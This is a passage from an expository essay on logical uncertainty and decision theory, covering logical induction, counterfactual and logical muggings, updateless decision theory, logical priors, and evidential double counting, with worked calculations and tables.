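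They measure this by how much an opponent could be sure of winning from you, divided by a sum that reflects the size of the bets. For a single mathematical quantity, one version of the measure is simply the distance between the true value and your price for it. Count Even as 1 and Odd as 0, and suppose Q is Even. A price of 0.5 is then incoherent to degree 0.5. If the calculator shows "even", your price goes to 0.99 and your incoherence falls to 0.01. If it shows "odd", your price goes to 0.01 and your incoherence rises to 0.99. On average, using the calculator leaves you at:

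0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0198

You can't tell which of these has happened without knowing Q. But the average is the same if Q is Odd, so you can expect the calculator to help.

Seidenfeld and colleagues show that updating by Bayes' rule is a good idea even for an incoherent person. Suppose you give 0.4 to "Q is Even and the display shows 'even'", 0.01 to "Q is Odd and the display shows 'even'", and 0.4 to "the display shows 'odd'". These should add up to 1 but add up to 0.81. Somebody offers you a bet on Even that they will cancel unless the display shows "even". If you follow Bayes' rule and price it at 0.4/0.41, or about 98%, you don't increase the rate at which an opponent can make you lose. Under fairly mild conditions, an incoherent person who keeps updating on independent readings almost surely ends up with the true value and no incoherence. One condition, which Nesov's calculator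 meets, is that the probabilities of the readings given each possible value are coherent.

Their main example uses random points to find a digit of pi. A square drawn inside a circle with its corners touching the circle covers 2/π of the circle's area, or about 63.66%. If you drop points at random in the circle, the fraction that lands in the square estimates 2/π, and therefore pi. In the example, 10^16 points put the fraction between 0.63661971 and 0.63661990 with a probability above 99.9%. That places pi between 3.141592 and 3.141593, so its sixth decimal is 2.

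They also describe a coherent way to do this, using an imaginary assistant devised by the statistician I. J. Good. The assistant drops the points and reports how many land in a region, but doesn't tell you that the region is the square. You can then be coherently unsure of the fraction, because for all you know it could be anything. The assistant, who knows that it is 2/π, turns your conclusion into one about pi. You could do the same with Q by having an assistant wire a lamp to the machine's parity check without telling you what the lamp means. Whether your uncertainty is coherent would then depend on how someone had described the number to you.

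The random points are good evidence for lukstafi's view of how people know things. The reasoning from the count to the digit would be the same whether a person dropped real grains of sand or had a computer simulate the points. But the method only works for early digits, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of points. Each further digit takes about 100 times as many points, so nobody could find the 10,000th digit this way.

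This approach is more useful for the joint probabilities than Hacking's or Garber's. In the strict theory, a mathematical quantity has the same value in every possible state, so "Q has the same parity here and there" is certain. Someone who separates the branches gives it 0.5 and is incoherent to degree 0.5, while someone who shares Q gives it 1 and is coherent on this point, even without knowing the parity. However, the measure assumes that arithmetic is the same in every state, so it can't persuade anyone who denies that. It also doesn't settle whether the counterfactual display should count as evidence.

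### Prices that nobody can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues keep the idea of betting but limit the opponent. A bookmaker who could make unlimited money from you with a limited amount of thinking shows that you are irrational, but one who just happens to know one digit of pi does not.

"Logical Induction" describes a hypothetical market that is open every day. On day n, the market sets a price between $0 and $1 for a share in each mathematical sentence, and the share pays $1 if the sentence is true. The prices serve as probabilities. A deductive process releases a growing list of theorems, much as mathematicians might add machine-checked proofs to a database, and D_n is the list on day n. A trader is a sequence of strategies, one for each day, for buying and selling at the market's prices. It is efficiently computable if the time needed to compute the strategy for day n grows no faster than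 some fixed power of n.

Write T_i for everything the trader buys, sells and pays on day i. A "world" W marks each sentence true or false, and it is plausible on day n if it respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything in D_n true. The trader exploits the market if the set of values

W(T_1 + T_2 + … + T_n), for every day n and every world W plausible on day n,

has a lower bound but no upper bound. In other words, the trader's possible losses are limited and its possible winnings are not. A market meets the logical induction criterion, relative to a deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it relative to that process. Garrabrant and colleagues call such a market a logical inductor.

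Suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. The trader's possible losses grow by 50 cents a day until the theorem appears in the database. After that, every share is worth $1, so the trader gains 50 cents a day. The market fails the criterion because these gains grow without limit, while the trader's possible losses never exceed what it had spent by the time the theorem appeared.

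The plausible worlds resemble Hacking's possibilities. A world where Q is Odd counts as plausible until the process has released enough theorems to exclude it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can meet the criterion for any deductive process. Their program combines the traders into one large trader, adding more of them each day, and looks for prices at which this large trader would not trade. Such prices exist because traders must respond smoothly to prices, without jumping from buying to selling.

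The criterion justifies something like Savage's odds. If a sequence of sentences looks random to every reasoner with the same computing time as the inductor, the inductor's prices approach the frequency with which the sentences are true. For "this digit of pi is a 7", the price approaches 10 cents, if the digits are that hard to predict. If the price stayed at 30 cents, a trader could sell a share each day, pay out $1 about one day in ten, and make 20 cents a day on average. To limit its possible losses, the trader would have to wait for old bets to settle before making many new ones.

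The 10% applies only to digits whose positions are much larger than the day number, such as digit 2^n on day n. Known methods can find the nth digit of pi in time roughly proportional to n, so a trader could calculate it by day n, and the price of the correct digit would approach $1. An inductor is therefore uncertain about what is hard to compute in the time available, much as lukstafi suggested. This uncertainty is a fact about the inductor's prices, and the digit itself is still fixed.

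The result guarantees very little about a single formula like Q. A logical inductor would still meet the criterion if you changed its prices on any finite number of days, so a price of 3 cents for Even today would not violate it. The guarantees concern the long run, which Garrabrant and colleagues admit could take a very long time to reach. In the limit, every theorem has a price of $1, so the 50% probability disappears.

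Garrabrant and colleagues disagree with lukstafi about the continuum, because you can find a digit of pi by thinking alone but have to look at a coin to learn how it landed. Yet their inductor gets its theorems from a database that it consults each day, which looks a lot like observing. The main difference from Nesov's calculator is that the database never makes a mistake.

An inductor supplies some joint probabilities. It assigns a probability to "Q is Even and R is Even" as well as to each part, and in the long run it learns which kinds of formulas tend to agree. You could also add symbols for the two displays and statements about how each depends on Q. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if you condition an inductor's probabilities on a new statement, the result is a logical inductor for the deductive process with that statement added. But the language has only one name for Q's value,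 so both branches share it unless you invent a second name. The display in the "odd" branch counts as evidence only if you write down a statement that connects it to Q.

It is also hard to use an inductor to work out what would follow if Q had the other parity. Garrabrant and colleagues say that a good reasoner should give sensible answers to such counterpossible questions, but that it is unclear whether theirs does. Before anyone has proved that Q is Even, you can get an answer by dividing the inductor's probability for "Q is Odd and the other calculators show 'odd'" by its probability for "Q is Odd". Once the proof is in the database, both probabilities fall towards zero, and soon you can no longer do the division.

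## Whether to keep the odds one gave before calculating

A logical inductor stops assigning 50% to Even once it has a proof of Q's parity, but the updateless answer to Omega still depends on that 50% after the proof. Decision theorists have mostly used bets, which put a price on such old odds, to argue about whether to keep acting on them.

### A coin toss and a digit of pi

In Nesov's counterfactual mugging, Omega tosses a coin. On tails it asks you for $100, and on heads it gives you $10,000 if you would have paid on tails.

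In his 2009 variant, Omega uses a digit of pi instead. It tells you that the 10,000th decimal digit is 8 and asks you for $100 because 8 is even. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given you $10,000, provided that you would have paid on learning that it was even.

Before you know the digit, even and odd each have a probability of 50%, so being someone who pays is worth $4,950 on average, just as it is with the coin. Once you know that the digit is 8, paying costs you $100 and gains you nothing, but if you keep the old odds, you still pay.

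The two sides disagree only when you are nearly certain that the digit is even. Suppose you check its parity on the unreliable calculator before Omega announces it, and the display shows "even". An offer to bind you to paying would then be worth 0.01 × $10,000 − 0.99 × $100 = $1, so even a person who updates should accept. After a second "even", accepting would lose about $99 on average. Binding yourself is worthwhile if you think the probability of odd is above 1 in 101.

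In 2009, Nesov thought the two versions were essentially the same and that an ideal reasoner should pay in both. He meant the digit to undermine the intuition that a coin could land either way but a logical truth could not. He also suggested treating the digit's position as what varies. The 10,000th digit is 8 and the 10,001st is 5, so picking one of those positions at random works like tossing a coin. He was less sure about people, who may stop caring about the other outcome once they know the real one. He had also already changed his mind about the original puzzle a couple of times.

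### A bargain over paperclips and staples

Wei Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012) adds a second party. You are a paperclip maximiser, an agent that cares only about how many paperclips there are. Omega has calculated the millionth digit of pi and arranged the universe accordingly:

| | Digit is odd | Digit is even |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the universe | you | a staple maximiser |
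| What the universe can produce | 10^10 paperclips or 10^20 staples | 10^20 paperclips or 10^10 staples |

Omega tells you that the digit is odd, and your own calculation gives the same result. A staple maximiser then asks you to hand over control, because you would have agreed to swap before you knew the digit. At that point, you could expect 0.5 × 10^10 = 5 × 10^9 paperclips without a swap and 0.5 × 10^20 = 5 × 10^19 with one, which is ten billion times as many. Now that you know the digit, honouring the swap means getting no paperclips instead of 10^10.

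Dai saw a problem whether the staple maximiser is right or wrong. If it is right, you should honour deals you would have made if you hadn't known facts you do know, and it is unclear how far to take this. You could also ask what you would have agreed to if you hadn't known that 1 + 1 = 2. If it is wrong, perhaps you should also have refused the swap before you knew the digit, even though it looked so good then.

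His practical example is two people deciding what goals to give an AI they are building together. They could fix the weight of each person's goals now, but the weights will probably look wrong once they know how capable the AI is and how efficiently it can serve each of them. They could let the AI work out the weights later, when it knows more. Or they could copy the staple maximiser and bargain as though they knew even less than they do.

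Nesov's first answer was that you should keep control. He thought agents in different branches can coordinate by setting aside only the knowledge they don't share. After a coin toss, one has seen heads and the other tails, so each must set the result aside. But both maximisers can calculate the same digit of pi. If they use that shared knowledge, they will favour the world consistent with that digit, and in that world the staple maximiser has nothing to offer you.

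Dai responded by moving the choice earlier. Suppose Omega explains the arrangement before you can calculate the digit, and offers to replace you with an agent that will hand over control. Accepting gives you a 50% chance of 10^20 paperclips instead of a 50% chance of 10^10, and Dai asked how anyone could justify refusing. If he is right, an agent that would later keep control has a reason to replace itself beforehand.

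This convinced Nesov that he was confused. It seemed wrong to him that learning the digit should leave you expecting less whichever way it turned out. He said he no longer knew the correct decision, and Dai said he was in a similar state. Nesov then returned to his first answer, reasoning that the 10^20 was available only to the loser, and that a winner who knows the digit has no reason to hand it over. In an edit to the same comment, he took that back too.

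### Writing the program in advance

Slepnev took up the problem in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, which returns to the mugging but adds Dai's timing. You will be able to calculate the digit when Omega asks for the money, but you have to settle on a way of deciding before then, when you can't. Under Dai's post, he had argued for paying in six steps:

1. A good decision theory always does what it would have committed to in advance.
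2. Committing in advance is like having an AI write another program that will act in its place.
3. Suppose the AI can't calculate the digit but the program will be able to. The program will face the mugging, and the AI will get the winnings.
4. The AI has only one thing to decide, which is whether the program pays when asked.
5. That decision amounts to accepting or declining a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even.
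6. An AI that makes bets on digits of pi should therefore accept, and should also pay in the mugging itself, even when it can calculate the digit.

Nesov objected to the fourth step, arguing that the AI could tell the program to calculate the digit and act on the result, much as it could tell the program to act on a future observation. Slepnev thought at first that this refuted his argument. But McAllister pointed out that Omega asks for money only if the digit is even, so an instruction about what to do when asked is already an instruction about what to do when the digit is even. A program that pays only if it calculates an odd digit therefore never pays.

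Nesov accepted this but concluded that the program should refuse, because being asked shows that the digit is even, and in that case there is no $10,000 to win. The disagreement is therefore about the first step. Nesov had called it dangerous because agents that coordinate now can use knowledge that nobody had when they could have made a commitment. Slepnev allowed that his argument might only show that it is odd to represent logical uncertainty with probabilities.

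Another commenter took a position between the two, arguing that an agent that finds itself refusing to pay has not necessarily had bad news, since its designers may have just been lucky. But they still built it badly, and it should change itself so that it pays in future. You could then keep your $100 today and still commit to paying in cases that depend on digits you don't yet know.

Slepnev's bet has a losing side, which critics can always point to. Chris_Leong devised a symmetric version in which paying seems to have no losing side. Omega tells you the parity of the 10,000th digit of pi and asks for $100 whichever it is. Omega then pays you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid on being told the opposite. The prediction concerns your response to a message, so Omega can make it without supposing that any arithmetic is false. There are four policies:

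| | Digit is even | Digit is odd |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay only if told "even" | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay only if told "odd" | $10,000 | −$100 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

Whatever the digit is, always paying beats never paying, so you don't need any odds to compare those two policies. Chris_Leong took this as a reason to pay in the original mugging too. But someone who knows that the digit is 8 would do even better by paying only if told "odd", which wins $10,000 and costs nothing. To prefer always paying to that policy, you need either the old odds or some reason to think your two responses must match.

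One commenter doubted that the argument from the symmetric version applies to the original. A person can pay in the symmetric version because paying leads to a better result in their own branch, and still refuse in the original, where it doesn't. Someone using evidential decision theory also gets the $9,900 if they believe the two responses are sufficiently correlated, so paying in the symmetric version doesn't show that a person has kept their old odds.

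The same commenter offered a card game that doesn't involve Omega. Alice gets a High or a Low card and may show it to Bob, who then says how likely he thinks it is to be High. Suppose Alice loses the square of that probability. If she always shows Low cards, Bob can work out that a hidden card is High, so she loses 0 with a Low card and 1 with a High one, an average of 0.5. If she never shows a card, Bob says 0.5 every time and she loses 0.25. A good player therefore hides even a Low card, although showing it would save her 0.25. Hiding Low cards is still the better policy if the cards are dealt by a random number generator whose output is a matter of calculation but which neither player can predict.

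Chris_Leong replied that if they play only once, Alice has no real reason to hide a Low card unless Bob is very good at predicting her. This seems right. Over many rounds, Alice will get some High cards, and her habit of hiding Low ones will benefit her. In a single round where the calculation gives Low, a High card was mathematically impossible, so the same problem arises as in the mugging.

### Paying because 2 + 2 = 4

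Slepnev found his own conclusion startling. A powerful enough agent may find the millionth digit of pi as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4. If it pays, it is in effect paying because 2 + 2 = 4 in order to help copies of itself in worlds where 2 + 2 = 5. It would have to keep following, forever, the probabilities that its creators gave to mathematical statements before they could check them. Slepnev called these probabilities a "logical prior".

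In comments on Slepnev's post, Nesov leaned towards refusing, based on his contrast between calculators and boxes. After the coin lands tails, the worlds where it landed heads are still in the collection, and an updateless agent gives them as much weight as before. But if the digit is even, it is even in every world, so your policy doesn't earn the $10,000 in any of them.

Nesov compared calculating the digit to learning more about your own goals, because it changes what every policy is worth and not only which part of a policy applies to you. An agent that has calculated the digit will judge its whole policy differently from how it did at the start, but at the start it could have predicted both judgements it might later make. Nesov didn't know how to balance the earlier and later points of view, and said only that for this puzzle the answer seemed to be not to pay.

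Nesov's contrast works best if you think of the heads worlds as existing somewhere. Most people think there is only one actual world, and that if the coin landed tails, nobody anywhere received $10,000. Chris_Leong added that in a deterministic universe the coin could not have landed any other way. The remaining difference is that you can describe a consistent world in which the coin landed heads, given what you knew before the toss, but not one in which the digit is odd. You never receive the $10,000 in either case, so anyone who pays for the coin but not for the digit has to explain why consistency should matter so much.

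One possible explanation is that an inconsistent world may contain nobody who could benefit from your policy. *Doubts about Updatelessness* argues that one kind of idealised predictor is surprisingly hard to fool into calculating a different digit without noticing. Some suppositions also make no sense for a particular agent. For example, if an agent chooses its policy by factoring matrices in a standard way, there is no answer to what it would choose if matrices could not be factored that way.

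The example of 2 + 2 = 4 makes keeping the old odds look worse than it is. A commenter on Slepnev's post suggested that a logical fact can stand in for a coin flip only if it is harder to prove than simple facts about the agent. If Omega's bet depended on something as simple as 1 ≠ 1, the agent would have worked it out beforehand and never accepted. A commenter on Dai's post proposed a similar cut-off at the moment you settle on your way of deciding. If you know the first digit of pi by then but not the millionth, you should commit on the basis of what you know.

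This gives Dai an answer about 1 + 1 = 2, but it makes the right decision depend on history. Two agents might have the same goals, knowledge and computing power, and differ only in that the designer of one had looked up the millionth digit. If Omega asks both for $100, then on this view only the agent whose designer had not looked up the digit should pay.

Dai has since become less confident in his own theory, updateless decision theory (UDT). In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he wrote in 2023 that he wasn't sure it was even on the right track. It had looked like a clear advance early on because it seemed to solve several problems at once, and nobody yet knew how long the remaining ones would stay open. One of these is how to make the most obvious idea of being updateless about logic work.

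### A prior over inconsistent theories

The most detailed attempt to build a logical prior came from the 2013 workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, mainly from Slepnev and Paul Christiano. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* describes the problem as a conflict between a "stupid" agent, which can't calculate the digit and should agree to pay, and a "smart" one, which finds the digit as obvious as 1 = 1 and should refuse. But if the stupid agent writes the smart one, it will want the smart one to pay.

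Slepnev and Christiano wanted an agent that pays in the mugging but still calculates the digit if someone offers it a plain bet. They represented its creators' ignorance by assigning weights to whole theories. For example, one theory might add "the billionth digit of pi is even" to the standard axioms of arithmetic, and another might add "the billionth digit of pi is odd". One of these theories is inconsistent, but the creators don't know which.

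Two earlier attempts had failed. The first built theories one axiom at a time and rejected only those with a short proof of a contradiction. It could get stuck on a theory that had no such proof but would have one if either a certain axiom or its negation were added. The second graded theories by how many simple consistency tests they passed, and used the grades to decide what would follow from a supposition. But a supposition could then have two contradictory consequences.

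The version that worked uses the workshop's method of generating random proofs. The agent does this within each theory and combines the results according to the weights. For the mugging, with equal weights, the result is:

| Program | Theory where the digit is even | Theory where the digit is odd | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

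So far, an agent like this would also treat a plain bet on the digit as a coin toss, and would accept it without doing the calculation. Slepnev and Christiano fixed this with an idea of Dai's, which is to have the agent choose a program to run instead of choosing an answer directly. Say that naming the digit's parity correctly wins $10 and naming it incorrectly loses $10:

| Program | Theory where the digit is even | Theory where the digit is odd | Average |
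|---|---|---|---|
| Say "even" | $10 | −$10 | $0 |
| Say "odd" | −$10 | $10 | $0 |
| Calculate the digit and name its parity | $10 | $10 | $10 |

The agent therefore calculates the digit when that helps under both theories. In the mugging, calculating doesn't help, because a program that pays only if the digit turns out to be odd does the same as one that refuses.

This shows that keeping the old odds need not mean ignoring mathematics. An agent can use a calculation for one purpose and set it aside for another, using the same prior to decide when to do each. But the agent inherits its weights from its creators, and people have no creators whose ignorance they could look up. A commenter on Slepnev's 2012 post had already distinguished the two cases, arguing that logical priors are very likely the right answer for deciding what kind of AI to write, but that Dai was asking the harder question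 of what decision theory he should follow himself.

In 2016, *Naturalistic Logical Updates* continued this work with a different prior, which, according to the post, leads an agent to endorse improvements to its beliefs. In *Is logic epistemically appropriate?*, from the same year, the author no longer thought it was enough for an agent's probabilities to become more consistent over time, because bets on logical coins seemed to require a decision theory that is also updateless about logic. The author still considered making probabilities more consistent over time the most promising approach overall.

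### Commitment and learning

An agent with a logical prior has to decide in advance which of its later discoveries may affect which decisions. Martín Soto argued in 2024 that no way of doing this is best in general, because there is a trade-off between learning and commitment. An agent that learns a digit of pi and lets its decisions depend on it will do better wherever the digit is useful, but will no longer coordinate with the version of itself that would have found the other parity. There are endless compromises between ignoring everything it learns and using all of it, and the agent faces the choice again with every piece of information.

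Soto argued that you can't avoid this by learning everything first and then deciding what to use. If your way of deciding depends on all the information, you have already lost the benefits of commitment, and if it doesn't, you are simply being updateless.

He thought muggings themselves would be rare, but that bargaining often has the same structure. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Say that winning is worth 10, swerving 0 and crashing −100. A driver who watches the other and responds sensibly will never crash, but anyone who knows this can win by refusing to swerve. It may therefore seem better to commit to going straight before thinking about the other driver at all. If the other driver makes the same commitment with probability q, yours is worth:

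10(1 − q) − 100q = 10 − 110q

This is positive if q is less than 1/11, or about 9%. If both drivers start out believing that q is below 1/11, both commit and they crash. Each made the best choice given their prior, but a little more thought about the other driver might have changed that prior.

One commenter suggested a simple rule of updating on calculations but not on observations. An agent that follows this rule never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly. It still pays when Omega tosses a coin, but refuses when Omega uses a digit of pi. The commenter thought that cases like the second would be uncommon, and that the agent could prepare for them by other means, such as building another agent that would pay. Soto answered that the agent would have to prepare before it had thought much about anything, so it might commit to something bad.

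Soto, citing the philosopher W. V. Quine, also doubted that there is a sharp line between learning by calculation and learning by observation. Another commenter defended the line, arguing that with unlimited computing power you could settle every mathematical question, but you would still have to look around to find out which possible world you were in. That difference is real and matches the two separate powers of Laplace's demon, but it doesn't make the rule easier to apply to Nesov's calculator, because the display gives you both kinds of information at once. Someone who updates on calculations but not on observations would first have to decide whether reading the display is a calculation or an observation.

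### An endless mugging

Abram Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (August 2024) tests the old odds by applying them repeatedly to one coin toss. Omega tosses a coin, it lands tails, and you pay $100. A week later Omega returns and asks for another $100 because of the same toss, and it will keep doing so every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, you would have received $10,000 for every week in which you would have paid on tails. By your prior, each week's payment is still worth $4,950 on average, so an updateless agent never stops paying. Demski expected many readers to feel foolish by the hundredth week, and to feel worse if Omega used a digit of pi instead of a coin.

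He thought the unease was justified, because an updateless agent may fail to learn. Suppose your prior gave a 50% chance to being born in a world of lizards who richly reward anyone whose policy is to update. If the rewards are large enough, you should refuse every mugging on Earth, no matter how long you have lived there without seeing one of these lizards. A realistic agent needs a broad prior to learn what world it is in, and such a prior is likely to include strange worlds like this one.

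Demski therefore considered a compromise he called "Eventual Learning". The agent acts on an out-of-date version of its beliefs, but keeps updating that version so that it eventually takes every fact into account. Suppose that in week t you use only what you had learned by week t/100, rounded down. In the endless mugging, you would pay for 99 weeks, losing $9,900, and then stop. By your prior, that policy is worth 0.5 × $990,000 − 0.5 × $9,900 = $490,050. If Omega tossed a new coin every week, you would never stop paying, because the latest toss would always be too recent for you to use.

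Demski used this to show that being updateless can conflict with learning, not to claim that rationality requires it. People take such learning for granted whenever they assume that an agent knows what problem it faces. An imaginary critic in his post objects that an agent that drops its old odds will wish it had bound itself earlier. Demski replies that the objection assumes the prior was a good one. Suppose an AI is to act on humans' prior probabilities, and its builders have narrowed these down to two candidates, one of which would lead to disaster. They would surely want the AI to find out which candidate is right and stop giving weight to the other. Demski thinks people are in the same position, because they are still working out which prior to endorse.

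The term "open-minded" comes from Macé, Clifton and Kollin's *Open-minded updatelessness*, which concerns agents that commit before they have thought of every relevant possibility. An open-minded agent that becomes aware of a new possibility revises its prior to include it and then reconsiders its plan. Replying to a critic of the proposal, they denied that this gives up anything of value, since the agent does what would have been best by the prior it now thinks it should have had from the start. A comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* adds that the original proposal also allowed an agent to revise its prior after reflecting on how to set priors.

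Neither kind of revision clearly excuses you from paying in the case of the digit of pi. You had considered both parities before you calculated, so learning that the digit is 8 doesn't reveal a new possibility. You could refuse only if reflection persuaded you that a good prior should never have given odd a probability of 50%. Disagreements about logical uncertainty are over whether a good prior should do so.

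### When Omega's reasoning uses the same evidence

Demski's imaginary critic also assumed that an updateless agent doesn't want to modify itself, and Demski replied that nobody had proved this, as far as he knew. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) proved it in *Understanding Trust* for the version of the theory that chooses a whole policy at once. They assume that an agent's reward depends only on what it does, not on how it thinks. For any policy that includes self-modification, there is then another that produces the same behaviour without it. The two are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They found this result unsatisfying, because an agent that settles everything in one step never has to trust its later decisions. The agent also judges policies by its own prior, so the proof doesn't show that the prior deserves to be kept.

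They consider the prior a serious problem when an agent is unsure about the results of calculations. A logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, so an agent that stuck to them would be following arbitrary numbers. They want such an agent to act as if it had updated whenever that is an advantage, and illustrate this with another kind of mugging.

Omega uses a biased coin, and before any tosses every degree of bias is equally likely. It shows you ten practice tosses and then makes the real toss. If the real toss lands heads, Omega asks you for $10. If it lands tails, Omega may pay you $100, depending on whether you would have paid on heads. If h of the practice tosses were heads, the chance that the real toss is heads is (h + 1)/12.

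If Omega considers only what you would do after seeing those same ten tosses, you should use them. Paying is worthwhile as long as the chance of heads is below 10/11, or about 91%:

- After nine heads, paying is worth (2/12) × $100 − (10/12) × $10 = $8.33.
- After ten heads, it is worth (1/12) × $100 − (11/12) × $10 = −$0.83.

Omega might instead pay you with a probability that depends on what you would do after every possible set of practice tosses. You should then pay regardless of how the tosses you saw came out. The coin is fair when averaged over all its possible biases, so always paying is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45.

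The agent is updateless in both versions. It acts on the practice tosses exactly when Omega's reasoning about the other outcome also takes them into account. This suggests that whether you should keep the odds you gave before calculating may depend on what Omega considers. You should use a preliminary calculation if the Omega that asks about pi considers only what you would do after that calculation, but set it aside if Omega considers what you would do whatever the calculation had shown.

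In *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, Wyeth (2025) is more doubtful about the whole approach. Wyeth grants that demanding consistency has led to useful techniques, but argues that it can conflict with learning when taken to extremes, and treats updateless decision theory as one such extreme.

Demski and his co-authors don't yet have a theory that treats calculations the way their example treats practice tosses. A policy specifies an action for each possible observation. The possible results of ten tosses are easy to list, but it is much harder to say what an agent observes when it changes its mind by thinking. They propose to count the agent's complete set of beliefs as the observation. But a sentence listing all of a logical inductor's current probabilities is far longer than any sentence to which it has yet given a probability, so the inductor can't work out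 how likely such an observation is. Demski and colleagues describe a modified inductor that avoids the length problem, and conjecture that a few further conditions would be enough for an updateless theory.

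## How branches are selected and evidence counted

In Demski and colleagues' mugging, whether you should use the practice tosses depends on what Omega takes into account. The answer to the calculator puzzle depends just as much on Omega's rule. Nesov stipulated that Omega writes on the sheet in every world where the display shows "odd", but many readers of the 2011 thread assumed some other rule, which explains many of the differences in their answers.

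### Which sheets Omega writes on

The commenter nshepperd listed several rules Omega might be following and the success rates under each. Under one of these rules, you should have Omega change the sheet from "odd" to "even" only if Omega picks cases where the calculator was correct more than 99% of the time.

To see how much the rule matters, take McAllister's 100 worlds again, with the same Q in all of them, a working calculator in 99, and a 50% chance of each parity. If Q is Even, 99 versions of you see "even" and one sees "odd". If Q is Odd, one sees "even" and 99 see "odd". Omega takes its command from those who see "even". Five possible rules give these results:

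| Where Omega writes | Sheets if Q is Even | Sheets if Q is Odd | "Even" is right | "Odd" is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On every sheet where the display shows "odd" | 1 | 99 | 1% | 99% |
| On one new sheet for each person who saw "even", next to a display that Omega sets to "odd" | 99 | 1 | 99% | 1% |
| On new sheets for each person who saw "even", after running the calculator 100 more times and keeping the runs that show "odd" | 99 | 99 | 50% | 50% |
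| Only on "odd" sheets where the calculator failed | 1 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Only on "odd" sheets where the calculator worked | 0 | 99 | 0% | 100% |

The first rule is Nesov's. Readers who would have Omega write "even" may be picturing something like the second, where each visit concerns a single imagined display and your own reading is the only evidence. Q has the same value in all 100 worlds under every rule, so two people can agree about arithmetic and still give opposite answers because they imagine Omega choosing sheets differently.

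You can get nshepperd's 99% threshold by letting Omega choose whom to visit. Let s be the share of its visits that go to people whose calculator was right. If yours was right, Q is Even, and there is one "odd" sheet in 100 that writing "even" would correct. If yours was wrong, Q is Odd, and there are 99 "odd" sheets that writing "even" would spoil. The average gain in correct sheets from each visit is:

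s × 1 − (1 − s) × 99 = 100s − 99

The gain is positive only if s is above 0.99. If Omega visits people without regard to whether their calculators worked, s is exactly 0.99 and the gain is zero.

Another commenter, FAWS, found the same tie by directly comparing the chances of helping and doing harm. Having Omega write "even" gives you a 99% chance of helping in 1% of the worlds and a 1% chance of doing harm in 99% of them. Since 0.99 × 0.01 equals 0.01 × 0.99, it would make no difference what you told Omega.

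Under Nesov's rule, though, the tie comes from counting one sheet 99 times. When Q is Even, 99 versions of you see "even" and give a command. All their commands concern the same sheet, but FAWS counts a separate correction for each one. When Q is Odd, only one version of you gives a command, and that command spoils 99 different sheets. The tie would be right if every visit came with its own set of sheets, as in the third row.

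### A bet that many copies take together

Paul Christiano's *EDT with updating double counts* describes a similar miscount in a simpler problem that doesn't involve Omega. You can bet on a mathematical statement X, such as "some square number leaves the same remainder as 139,926 when divided by 314,159." You start out 50% confident in X. You then check X with a calculator that is right 99% of the time, and it returns "true." It seems clear that you should now bet as if you were 99% sure of X.

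The "EDT" in the title stands for evidential decision theory, which takes into account everything your choice is evidence for. Suppose the universe is so large that it contains N copies of you, each facing this bet with their own calculator, and that you care about the total winnings of all the copies, not only your own. The copies who see "true" reason exactly as you do, so if you bet, they bet.

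The bet wins $1 if X is true and loses $1,000 if X is false. For one person who is 99% sure, it is terrible:

0.99 × $1 − 0.01 × $1,000 = −$9.01

Now include the copies. If X is true, 0.99N of them see "true" and bet, and together they win $0.99N. If X is false, only 0.01N see "true" and bet, and together they lose $10N. If you have already updated to 99%, you weight these totals by 0.99 and 0.01:

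0.99 × $0.99N − 0.01 × $10N = $0.88N

The bet now looks good. You would accept any odds up to 0.99² to 0.01², which is 9,801 to 1, or a probability of about 99.99%. Those odds would be right if you had run the calculator twice and it had shown "true" both times, but you ran it only once. You counted the display twice, first to decide how likely X is and then to work out how many copies would be betting with you.

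If you keep the prior probabilities and only count copies, the bet is worth 0.5 × $0.99N − 0.5 × $10N = −$4.505N, and you refuse it. You would then accept odds of at most 99 to 1, which matches the 99% confidence that seemed right at first. Christiano therefore drops the updating and keeps the counting, which he thinks is built into evidential decision theory. On his account, "99% sure" describes how you end up betting and shouldn't be an input to the calculation. The updateless calculation for Omega uses the same method.

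### Why the copies have to share X

The second factor of 99 arises only because X is the same for every copy. Suppose instead that each copy has its own coin in its own sealed box, with a scanner that is right 99% of the time, and bets on heads after the scanner shows "heads". About half of the copies see "heads", and about 99% of those are right. That is so however your own coin landed, so your coin tells you nothing about how many others are betting or how they will do. You get roughly:

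N/2 × (0.99 × $1 − 0.01 × $1,000) = −$4.505N

Updating on your scanner first barely changes this total, because it affects only what you expect for your own coin, so you refuse the bet either way.

X doesn't have to be mathematical. If all the copies pointed their scanners at one coin, its position would determine how many saw "heads", and someone who updated and then counted copies would get 9,801 to 1 again. Christiano uses a mathematical statement because it is the clearest example of something distant copies would share.

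It is also easier to accept that X is the same for all these copies than that Q is the same across branches. The copies all live in one universe, and nobody in this debate thinks that arithmetic varies within a universe. Someone who thinks Q can have a different value in a counterfactual branch can still agree with everything in Christiano's example.

FAWS's tie and Christiano's bet contain the same two factors:

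| | "Even" on the "odd" sheets | Betting after seeing "true" |
|---|---|---|
| Odds after updating on your display | 99 to 1 | 99 to 1 |
| Sheets or bettors affected, in the two cases | 1 to 99 | 99 to 1 |
| Both factors multiplied | 1 to 1 | 9,801 to 1 |
| Second factor only | 1 to 99 | 99 to 1 |

If your display was right, Omega writes in few places, because it writes where the display disagreed with yours, while Christiano's copies bet in many, because they bet where it agreed. The second factor therefore cancels the first in Omega's problem, which gives FAWS's tie, and multiplies it in Christiano's, which gives 9,801 to 1. The 9,801 to 1 is a reason to distrust the method behind the tie, even if the tie looked like a reasonable compromise.

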